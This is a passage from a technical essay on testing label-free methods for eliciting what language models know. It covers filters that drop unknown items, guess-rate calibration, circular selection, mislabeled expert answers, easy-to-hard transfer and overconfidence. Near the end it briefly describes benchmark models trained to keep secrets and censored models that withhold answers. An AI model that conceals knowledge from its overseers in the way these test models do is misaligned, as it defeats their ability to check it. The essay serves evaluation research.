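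Models also sometimes miss items they know, which makes the formula's estimate too low. If a model misses 10% of the items it knows and guesses the rest with 50% accuracy, an overall accuracy of 80% implies that it knows 75% of the items, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.80. A model that knows 60% of the items and never misses those would also score 80%, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

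One way to reduce guessing is to let the model decline to answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared scoring rules on 31 models, including one that combined the exam penalty with an option to abstain. The strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, whereas Command-R+ often did. Abstentions therefore depend partly on a model's general tendency to decline, so a tester can't treat them as a list of the items the model doesn't know.

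Under another of the paper's rules, the model lists the options it considers wrong. The researchers checked whether that list included the option the model had chosen as correct. Smaller models and those without reasoning tended to contradict themselves more often. A tester with multiple-choice items could use the same check to drop some of the guesses, but would need a second prompt per item.

### Lucky answers and rephrasing

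The correction estimates how many items the model got right by luck, but not which ones. To filter those out, the tester can ask each question in three ways and keep only the items the model gets right every time. If guesses were independent and each had a 50% chance of being right, the model would pass on one in eight of the items it doesn't know. The filter would keep the 60% of items that the model knows and another 5% by luck, so lucky items would make up about 8% of those kept, down from 25%.

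Guesses on real rephrasings are not independent, because the same parameters produce all of them. Suppose a model's training data included no research on learning styles but many articles debunking fashionable teaching methods. The model may then reject a claim about learning styles in every wording, and three correct answers would be no better evidence than one. The table shows how much this matters. A fixed guess is one that stays the same in all three wordings, and we assume the model passes every item it knows.

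| Filter | Items kept, guess rate 50% | Lucky share of those kept | Items kept, guess rate 20% | Lucky share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 80% | 25% | 80% | 6% |
| Three rephrasings, independent guesses | 65% | 8% | 75% | 0.3% |
| Three rephrasings, half the guesses fixed | 72.5% | 17% | 78% | 3% |
| Three rephrasings, all guesses fixed | 80% | 25% | 80% | 6% |

Rephrasings are more useful when they change the correct reply, as negating a statement does. For multiple-choice questions, Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options over eight attempts so that the correct answer appeared twice in each of the four positions. A model that always picks the first option is then right only a quarter of the time. Neither technique catches a guess based on the claim's meaning, such as rejecting anything that sounds like a teaching fashion.

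Extra rephrasings also exclude some items the model knows. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time on items it knows, and its errors are independent, it will pass all three rephrasings on only 73% of those items.

### Filter rules and their errors

The tester also has to decide which methods an item must pass. The simplest rule keeps the items the model answers correctly under ordinary prompting. Other rules use few-shot prompting, probing and fine-tuning to estimate the model's ceiling, and keep an item if it passes any one of these methods or only if it passes all three.

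In an invented example, a balanced testbed has 1,000 items, and the model knows 600 of them. Ordinary prompting brings out 60% of the known answers, and each ceiling method brings out 85%. The guess rate is 50% for every method, and the methods' errors are independent.

| Rule: the answer is correct under | Known items kept | Known items dropped | Unknown items kept | Lucky share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
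| Ordinary prompting | 360 | 240 | 200 | 36% |
| Any of three ceilings | 598 | 2 | 350 | 37% |
| At least two of the three | 564 | 36 | 200 | 26% |
| All three ceilings | 368 | 232 | 50 | 12% |

Selecting questions by ordinary prompting drops those on which elicitation fails. If the model knows the expert answer on learning styles but gives the popular one when asked, the knowledge is counted as missing under this rule. The rule also misses answers that only a probe can detect, like those that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced in 1,000 attempts. It is suitable for collecting questions the model can readily answer, but not for finding failed elicitation.

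The "any" rule keeps almost all the known items, but it also keeps most of the unknown ones, and more of them with each method the tester adds. With five methods instead of three, it would keep 97% of the unknown items. The rule works best when guesses almost never succeed, as with the names and dates in WikiProfile.

The "all" rule has the opposite problem. It drops an item whenever one method fails, so a single poor ceiling can empty the set. But the items it keeps are the ones the model is most likely to know, which matters most when the tester wants to attribute a wrong answer to a label-free method. For estimating how much the model knows in total, correcting each ceiling for guessing is better than counting the items that pass this rule.

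The 12% in the table is optimistic because real ceilings don't err independently. All three learn from the same golden labels and can pick up the same cue in the wording. If they do, they will pass the same unknown items, so their agreement adds little evidence. A tester can reduce this overlap by training the probe on unrelated facts and the fine-tuned model on another field.

### How researchers separate ignorance from error

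In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) filtered questions for three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two large collections with short answers, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They put three solved examples before each question, then collected the model's most probable answer and five more sampled with a little randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference answer, and as ignorant if none did. They left out questions with one to five matches.

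They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts. One told the model to be truthful, another was written in the voice of a character, a third contained typing errors and suggested that a mediocre result would do, and a fourth opened with three wrong answers to other questions. The models failed on 4–24% of the questions they had just answered correctly six times, most often with the prompt that opened with wrong answers. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt and the Arctic fox when told to be truthful. The milder prompts contained one solved example instead of three, which may explain some of these failures.

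To test the classification, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual whatever problems the text contained. It corrected 9–51% of the errors on known questions and 1–3% of those on questions the model had seemed not to know. The corrections on known questions are unsurprising, since the researchers had selected those questions because another prompt produced the right answer. The low rate on the other questions is more informative, because it shows that this kind of prompt seldom produced a right answer when the model had seemed not to know it. The researchers attribute these few corrections to misclassified questions.

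The verdicts were also fairly stable when the researchers varied the procedure. They classified 1,000 TriviaQA questions under eight configurations, which differed in the solved examples, the randomness, the number of answers and their length. On average, two configurations agreed on 92–94% of the questions. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when one of the two had no solved examples. A stable verdict isn't necessarily correct, since every configuration relied on the model producing the answer.

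In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) continued this work with a different check, steering. They averaged a model's activations over correct answers and over wrong ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model was answering. They reasoned that steering supplies no facts, so it can help only where the model already has the knowledge. Steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones.

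These figures support the classification for groups of questions but not for individual ones. Steering left about four-fifths of the errors on known questions uncorrected, so a question may be known even if steering does not correct the answer. The researchers also computed a separate steering direction for each group, so the two groups did not receive exactly the same treatment.

In *HACK*, fewer than 6% of the questions got a mix of correct and incorrect answers across repeated attempts. We would expect this on questions that ask for a name if a model either knows the answer or has almost no chance of guessing it. Such consistency would be a problem on true-or-false questions, because a model with a slight lean towards "false" might give that answer all six times, and the filter would count the question as known if "false" happened to be correct.

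The two studies also show why a tester has to filter the questions separately for each model: a list of questions that one model knows would include many that another doesn't. In the 2024 study, two models both knew about 80% of the TriviaQA questions that at least one of them knew. For Natural Questions, the share was about 60%.

A model's confidence isn't a good substitute for a filter. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can give a wrong answer with certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. So a model that firmly answers "true" about learning styles may still hold the expert answer.

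The rule that a model doesn't know an answer if it gets zero out of six attempts correct works badly for questions where lay and expert answers differ, because a model that knows both answers but prefers the popular one could also fail six times. Before counting such a question as unknown, the tester should at least ask the model what specialists think and try measuring its best performance with golden labels.

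### Calibration on items the model cannot know

The guess rate of a filter is hard to work out in theory, but a tester can measure it. The tester runs the filter on items that the model cannot possibly know and counts how many pass. If a share $u$ of these items passes, and a share $A$ of the testbed does, then the estimated share of known items is

$$k = \frac{A-u}{1-u},$$

provided that the filter passes every item the model knows. Suppose 70% of the testbed passes. If 12% of the unknowable items pass as well, the model knows about 66% of the testbed, and about 6% of the kept items are lucky. If 30% of them pass, the figures are 57% and 18%. The tester needs a fair number of these items. With 12 passes out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 20%.

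Events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, are the obvious source of questions whose answers the model has not seen. The event itself must be new, not just the text about it. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) needed text that their models could not have memorised, so they used Wikipedia articles created after the cutoff and excluded older articles with recent edits. That was enough for their purpose, but a new article can describe an old event that the model read about elsewhere.

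Expert judgements published after a model's training cutoff are poor choices for questions it cannot know the answer to, because it may be able to derive them. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with panels of leading economists on 885 propositions published between 2011 and 2026. For two of the models, the study tested whether error jumped at the training cutoff, measuring error as the distance between the model's answer and the economists' most common answer on a five-point scale. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, error rose by 0.213 points just after the cutoff (p = 0.028). For Claude 3 Haiku, the change of −0.053 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.664).

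The jump for Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests that the model had partly relied on having read about the earlier propositions. The evidence is modest because it comes from one of two tests and because propositions after the cutoff may also have been more contested. Across the whole period, errors rose slightly with the year of publication, but about 74% of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists. They warn that the result for Claude 3 Haiku does not prove that the model handles new propositions equally well.

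For calibration, the size of the jump matters less than what the models could still answer after it. A model may be able to judge a new tariff proposal from general principles, as an economist often can. If a tester treated such propositions as unknowable, they would count every answer the model worked out as a lucky guess and overestimate the guess rate. Outcomes that nobody could have derived, such as which of two evenly matched candidates won an election, are safer to use.

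These items should also resemble the testbed. A model's training data contains no public opinion about the outcome of a future event, so its guesses may be right 50% of the time on such events but 20% of the time on a popular misconception. One remedy is to choose events for which most people's expectations are on record, half with outcomes that confirmed those expectations and half with outcomes that contradicted them, and to measure the guess rate separately for each half. Ahdritz and colleagues similarly balanced the categories their probes had to distinguish and evened out the words just before each prediction, so that the probes could not succeed through trivial patterns.

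Made-up claims are another kind of unknowable item. The tester invents a supplement, writes "this supplement shortens jet lag" in three wordings, and tosses a coin to decide whether "true" or "false" counts as correct. The model then has a 50% chance of guessing any single question correctly, so the test only measures whether it repeats its guess across wordings. If 12.5% of such items pass all three wordings, the guesses are independent. If 50% pass, the model repeats the same guess every time. A figure of 31% would match the row in the earlier table where half the guesses are fixed.

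A third approach is to withhold the information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes questions about a value missing from a supplied document. The researchers decided in advance whether the information would be available, then judged whether the model's reply suited that condition. Deciding this beforehand is sensible for any calibration set, because a tester who sees the replies first may be tempted to reclassify an item the model got right.

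### Circular selection

The tester needs separate scores for selecting the items and for setting the ceiling, because reusing the same scores makes the ceiling too high. Suppose a fine-tuned model knows 600 of 1,000 items and guesses on the other 400, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. It gets 800 right, and the tester keeps only those, so its score on the kept items is 100%. A second fine-tuned copy that makes fresh guesses will get the 600 known items right and about 100 of the 200 that the first copy guessed correctly, for a score of about 87.5%.

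The inflated ceiling makes a label-free method look worse than it is. A method that brings out everything the model knows and guesses the rest scores 87.5% on the kept items, the same as the fresh copy. With a baseline of 50%, it recovers 75% of the gap to the circular ceiling of 100%, so the remaining quarter looks like failed elicitation. If the fresh copy's score is used as the ceiling instead, the method recovers the whole gap.

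Luck still affects which items are selected, even when the tester uses out-of-fold scoring and separates the folds carefully. This scoring keeps an item's label out of the training that produces the verdict, but the tester still uses that label to decide whether the verdict was correct.

The remedy is to collect two sets of scores, one to select the items and another, from different wordings and training examples, to set the ceiling. Running the same prompt again is not enough, because a model with a fixed guess will repeat it, and the items it guessed correctly by luck will still look known. It helps to select with one method and measure with another, such as a probe for the filter and few-shot prompting for the ceiling. A tester who wants to compare two ceilings should select the items with a third method, since a filter based on a probe favours the probe.

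A tester who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the clearest difference between a method and its ceiling is also selecting items based on the final result. The tester can avoid this by fixing the filter on one part of the testbed and applying it unchanged to the rest.

### Wrong expert labels

A filter compares the model's answers with the golden labels, so an error in a label looks like missing knowledge. If a label misstates the experts' view, a model that knows the right answer will fail every rephrasing, and the filter will drop the item as unknown. A model without the knowledge may still pass, either by luck or because it has learned the same mistake.

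Contested questions carry the greatest risk. Gürdal and Torul count the most common answer among the economists as correct, even when as few as 40% of them chose it. They acknowledge that this treats agreeing with the dominant view as the same thing as being right. The models' errors grew as the economists' votes became more spread out. Some of those errors may reflect a lack of knowledge, but others may come from questions that have no settled expert answer. A tester can reduce the problem by using only questions on which a large majority of experts agree.

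A strict scoring rule has a similar effect. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of their responses and the models in 0.1%, so a model that shares the economists' view will often give the milder answer and be marked wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the most common answer exactly on 64.6% of the propositions and came within one step of it on 95.4%. The second figure overstates the model's knowledge because it counts "uncertain" as a match for "agree". For a filter, it would be better to score only whether the model agrees or disagrees with a proposition.

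Even short factual answers are sometimes marked wrong when they are correct. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 apparent mistakes by hand for *HACK* and found that one was essentially correct but worded differently from the reference answer.

Disagreement between the model and the label can help a tester find bad labels. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for what is knowable. When a small model was unsure of the next word and a large one was confident, they inferred that the small model lacked knowledge. A tester can similarly give the dropped items to a larger model. If it gives the expert answer, the label is probably sound. If several strong models consistently reject the label and give the same alternative, with reasons, a specialist should check the item before the tester records it as unknown. The models' agreement alone doesn't justify changing the label, because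 they may all be repeating a popular belief.

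## What is lost when difficult questions are dropped

No method can elicit an expert answer that a model neither knows nor can derive. Keeping such items in a lay–expert testbed therefore makes good methods look worse than they are, and it adds noise to comparisons because two methods differ on these items mostly by luck. A known-item filter is meant to remove these items, but it can also remove items that the test needs.

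### One testbed, three scores

Suppose a testbed has 1,000 items, each with a wrong popular answer. Under ordinary prompting, the model gives the expert answer on 600 of them, the recalled items. It has encoded the expert answer to another 200, the hidden items, but does not produce it that way. It has not encoded the expert answer to the remaining 200, the unknown items. Label-free method A gives the expert answer on 95% of the recalled items, 30% of the hidden ones and 20% of the unknown ones, where it mostly gives the popular answer. Method B differs only on the hidden items, where it gives the expert answer 80% of the time.

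| Items kept | Number | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 67% | 77% |
| Items that a perfect probe identifies as known | 800 | 79% | 91% |
| Items the model answers correctly under ordinary prompting | 600 | 95% | 95% |

On the full set, method A gets 570 + 60 + 40 = 670 items right. Even a method that elicited everything the model knows would score only 84%, because it would still miss most of the unknown items. The probe-based filter removes this limit and widens the gap between the methods from 10 points to 12.5.

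The filter based on ordinary prompting raises method A's score to 95% by removing all the hidden items. Method A failed on 140 hidden items and 30 recalled ones, so the filter discards most of the failures the test was meant to find. It also makes the two methods look equally good, although method B brings out 100 more expert answers.

Real probes make mistakes. If the probe detects only half of the hidden answers, it keeps 700 items and method A scores 86%. The extra seven points come entirely from the probe's errors. The answers that a probe misses may also be the hardest for label-free methods, in which case the score would rise further.

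The choice of questions can also change which method looks best. Casademunt and colleagues built their test of censored models from questions the model answered poorly, the opposite of filtering for known items. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, and the researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately over five attempts. They used ten for development and 90 for testing. They preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false replies to questions that the model always refused. If they had chosen the refused questions, the unmodified model would have looked much worse, and they expect that removing the direction in the activations associated with refusal would have easily beaten the other techniques.

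### Rare topics and comparisons between models

A filter based on ordinary prompting removes a larger share of obscure topics than of popular ones, because strong models recall rare facts less reliably than they store them. Based on Calderon and colleagues' figures for Gemini 3 Pro, such a filter would keep about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. On a lay–expert testbed, it would probably remove some findings that specialists know but seldom write about for the public.

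Dropping the questions a model cannot answer also leaves a different set for each model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on 4,000 short factual questions. The models declined to answer 57–78% of the questions and answered 11–21% correctly. They agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56–0.65. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. If two models each fail on 70% of the questions and kappa is 0.6, each fails on more than a quarter of the questions the other can answer.

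Scores on separately filtered sets are therefore hard to compare. Suppose a small model has the knowledge to answer 600 easy items, and a large model has the knowledge to answer those and 200 harder ones. A label-free method elicits expert answers to 90% of the easy items from both models and to 50% of the harder items from the large model. After filtering, the method scores 90% on the small model and 80% on the large one, even though it obtained 540 expert answers from the small model and 640 from the large one. A reader might conclude that the method works less well on better models. Using only the items that both models have the knowledge to answer would make the scores comparable but limit the test to the weaker model's knowledge.

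### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers often hope for easy-to-hard generalization, where a method trained on easy questions, which people can label reliably, also works on hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to justify relying on it. Researchers can learn enough about generalization to predict it, or they can get better at checking performance on the hard task itself. They can't do the second with a test set that has no hard questions.

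Early results were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. The baseline was accuracy without examples, and the ceiling was accuracy with hard examples.

Hase and colleagues used four datasets, including school science questions and high-school and college questions from MMLU. They defined difficulty mainly in human terms, such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. With eight or ten examples in the prompt, easy examples recovered 70–100% of the gap in Llama 2 70B. Linear classifiers and light fine-tuning gave broadly similar results, although fine-tuning on easy problems worked less well for GSM8K. The researchers suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the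 question is.

Larger differences in difficulty weakened the effect. On college science questions, examples from 8th-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, but examples from 3rd-grade science recovered only 57%. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to questions that people cannot label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in training.

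Training on easy examples can even give a higher ceiling than training on hard ones if experts often mislabel the hard ones. Hase and colleagues trained a classifier on MMLU questions and deliberately mislabeled some of them, with an error rate twice as high for hard questions as for easy ones. Once the error rate reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, training on the easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard test questions. On a lay–expert testbed, labels on settled questions might similarly elicit more of the model's knowledge than labels on contested ones.

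Later work found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the past results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

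where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 88% for a question two units easier than the model's ability and 12% for one two units harder.

The researchers sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the test questions became either harder or easier than the training questions. Accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on other easy groups but much worse on questions of medium difficulty or harder.

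Kordi and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with earlier studies to how difficulty is defined. Questions that people find hard are often easy for models, and vice versa. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. A set of questions that are hard for people will therefore include many that are easy for models, which makes transfer look better.

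The training also differed. Hase and colleagues obtained their main results by putting a few examples in a base model's prompt, whereas Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of models already trained as assistants, making five passes through the data. Damage from fine-tuning may therefore explain some of the poor transfer.

Missing knowledge could explain why training on easy questions did little to improve accuracy on hard ones. It does not explain well why accuracy sometimes fell below its starting level, because the same model had answered more of those questions correctly before training. Nobody would have seen these failures if the hard questions had been dropped.

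Other results are mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a seven-billion-parameter math model had difficulty generalizing both from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its own attempts. Average scores after training on school problems and after training on very advanced ones differed by less than two points. But the stronger model supplies information that a label-free method would not have, so this result is weak evidence about elicitation. In both papers, training on a mixture of difficulties generally worked best.

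A filter based on ordinary prompting removes most of the questions that could show whether a given model lacks knowledge or elicitation failed. Under the Rasch model, it keeps 88% of questions whose difficulty is two units below the model's ability, but only 12% of those two units above it. A label-free method could then do well on nearly all the remaining questions and still fail on harder questions whose answers the model has encoded.

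### Questions that call for uncertainty

People would use label-free methods on questions whose answers they don't know, so they couldn't first use expert answers to remove the questions the model can't answer. Canavan and colleagues therefore argue that real datasets will probably include questions the model should be uncertain about, given what it knows. They tested whether existing methods give low confidence on such questions.

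#### The impossible-task experiment

Canavan and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. The claims came from a collection of typically liberal and conservative statements. GPT-4o mini rewrote them so that nobody could objectively label them correct or incorrect, and it added a question for each, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Every item, mathematical or political, was then a question followed by a claim that answers it.

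The researchers applied prompting and probing methods to Llama 3.1 70B, which judged each claim without writing out its reasoning. Each method produced a truth score for every claim. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

The researchers used two measures. One was the AUROC on the mathematics items. The other, relative confidence, compared the spread of the mathematics scores $G$ with that of the political scores $P$:

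$$R = \frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. The table gives invented examples. In the first four rows, correct solutions score +2 and incorrect ones −2.

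| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | All 0 | 100% |
| +2 or −2 | Half +1, half −1 | 80% |
| +2 or −2 | Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| +2 or −2 | All +2 | 67% |
| All close to −2 (variance 0.25) | All close to +2 (variance 0.25) | 3% |

The first row is the ideal result. In the third, the method is as confident about politics as about mathematics. In the last, the method has learned to distinguish the two subjects, but its scores give almost no information about which solutions are correct. The fourth row shows a weakness in the measure. A method that rated every political claim as certainly true would still get 67%, because the claims' scores do not vary.

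Some methods were good at recognising correct solutions to the mathematics items, with an AUROC above 0.8. But relative confidence was below 60% for every label-free method and every method trained on easier labeled questions. If the two sets of scores have the same average, this means the political scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematics scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS, a label-free probe, mostly separated mathematics from politics. One combination of probes was less accurate on the mathematics itself. Bootstrapping, which reuses the model's own labels as examples, did well on mathematics but treated the political claims as ordinary facts. Canavan and colleagues report on their project page that it ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers correct.

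The researchers also trained ceilings using information about which items had no correct answer. They gave political claims a target of 0.5 for the probe and the label "indeterminate" in the few-shot prompt. The probe produced roughly the desired pattern of scores. This is only weak evidence that the model represents the limits of its own knowledge, because a probe could get the same result by detecting that a claim is about politics.

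#### How far the result extends

Canavan and colleagues warn that the mixture of mathematics solutions and political claims is artificial. The two are so different that some methods sorted them by source, which would be harder in a realistic dataset where known and unknown questions look alike. The researchers also did not test methods that fine-tune the model.

A political claim with no correct answer also differs from an expert question whose answer the model lacks. A method might be overconfident about gun rights because it treats "correct" as "agreeable", yet give cautious estimates on an unfamiliar economics question. The experiment shows that methods can be accurate on mathematics and overconfident elsewhere, but it doesn't show how confident they would be when the model lacks the expert answer.

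There is also evidence that models can learn to express doubt without labels showing which answers are correct. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), six models with up to eight billion parameters learned when to decline short factual questions. The training used the probabilities the models gave to their own words as a measure of confidence. The researchers detected no difference between this method and training with correctness labels. However, the confidence measure could fail on a lay–expert testbed, because models can be confident in popular misconceptions.

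#### Why a filtered set hides overconfidence

If Canavan and colleagues had removed the political claims, they would have seen only that bootstrapping worked well on mathematics. Filtering can hide a failure on a lay–expert testbed too. Suppose method A in the 1,000-item example reports 95% confidence in every answer. It is right on 95% of the items that remain after a filter based on ordinary prompting, so its confidence looks justified. But the filter removed the 200 unknown items, on which the method is equally confident and right only 20% of the time.

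The filter based on a perfect probe does better, because the mismatch on the hidden items remains visible. But it cannot show whether the method is cautious when the model lacks the answer, because the model knows the answer to every remaining item. Scoring confidence on these known items does not help, because a method that is always certain would get the same score as one that is certain only when the model knows the answer.

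### Alternatives to dropping items

#### Scoring unknown items separately

The tester can keep the unknown items as a separate group on which the model should express uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly scores models on questions they should decline to answer, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or too little context. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* defines a third category, neither true nor false, in a way that suits a lay–expert testbed. A statement belongs in this category when the model's knowledge does not sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. The same statement, such as "Learning styles do not affect results", could therefore be true for one model and neither for another.

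If a method gives a probability $p$ that a statement is true, the tester can score it with the squared error $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A probability of 0.5 always gives an error of 0.25. On the unknown items in the 1,000-item example, a method that is 95% confident but right 20% of the time has an average error of 0.72. The group should also include unknown items on which the public is right, or a method could lower its error by assigning low probabilities to popular beliefs. With equal numbers of both, a method that repeats popular belief with 95% confidence would be right about half the time and still have an average error of about 0.45.

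Letting the model answer "unknown" is simpler but can mislead. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) re-asked true-or-false questions that models had answered with "unknown", this time without that option. The models answered 52.5–83.4% of them correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Corrected for guessing, these figures imply that the models knew the answers to about 5–67% of the questions they had declined, and about 32% overall.

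*I-CALM* (2026) uses a two-stage test to check whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong. The model first answers or declines each question, then must give its best guess on those it declined. Suppose method A declines 200 of the testbed's 1,000 questions and guesses wrong on 150 of them. Counting both answers and guesses, it gets 330 of the 1,000 questions wrong and 670 right. It has therefore declined 45% of the questions it would get wrong and 7% of those it would get right. Declining 200 questions at random would give about 20% for both.

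On a lay–expert testbed, this test also needs the filter's results, because a model whose best guess is the popular answer may still hold the expert one. If it does, declining was better than giving a wrong answer, but the method still failed to elicit the expert answer. The tester should therefore report results separately for recalled, hidden and unknown items.

#### Reporting several filter strengths

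A tester can also report the score on the full set and after each filter, with the number of items kept. For method A, the scores would be 67%, 79% and 95%. Failed elicitation lowers the score from 95% to 79% when the hidden items return, and missing knowledge lowers it further to 67%. A reader who saw only the 95% would not learn the size of either effect. This interpretation assumes that the filters sort the items accurately, so the tester should also report the filters' estimated error rates.

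*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) provides an example from a related test, which gave models multiple-choice questions with no valid option, so the right response was to decline. One filter removed questions whose remaining options might still include an acceptable answer. The paper also reports results for only the questions that each model reliably answered correctly in their original form. The table shows how often GPT-5-mini declined on one dataset.

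| Questions | All | Only those it reliably answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before removing ambiguous questions (1,237) | 79.8% | 84.3% |
| After removing them (1,118) | 89.0% | 91.4% |

The four figures together show that ambiguity explains more of the errors than missing knowledge does. The model still chose an invalid option 8.6% of the time after both restrictions, so neither problem fully explains its behaviour. Any one of these figures alone would have supported a narrower conclusion.

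#### Models that hold known facts

Researchers can avoid filtering by training a model on the facts it is meant to know, as with the quirky models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduces three families of models trained to keep secrets and publishes them as a benchmark. Because the researchers know each model's secret, they can count every failure to uncover it as failed elicitation, provided the training worked. In their tests, methods that used only the model's replies and methods that used its internal activations both helped uncover the secrets.

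However, a planted secret may behave differently from ordinary knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues point out that training one into a model may produce a narrow change that is easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test. They propose censored models as a more natural alternative, because developers trained them for use, not for an experiment. But what these models know is less certain. The researchers took their reference facts from another model of similar ability, GPT-4.1 mini, and dropped facts that appeared in fewer than three of its 20 replies. This would make the facts more reliable but again tend to remove obscure ones.

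A tester could build a lay–expert testbed by fine-tuning a model on documents about invented subjects. For some subjects, 20 documents might report a research finding while 2,000 repeat a contrary popular belief. For others, the documents would contain only the popular belief, so the finding would be unknown to the model. The tester could make the expert answers easier or harder to elicit by changing the number of research documents, and could check that the model had stored them by asking it to complete the original passages. This would provide hidden and unknown items without a filter. However, invented subjects have the same drawback as planted secrets, so a method that succeeds here would still need testing on real questions, including difficult ones.
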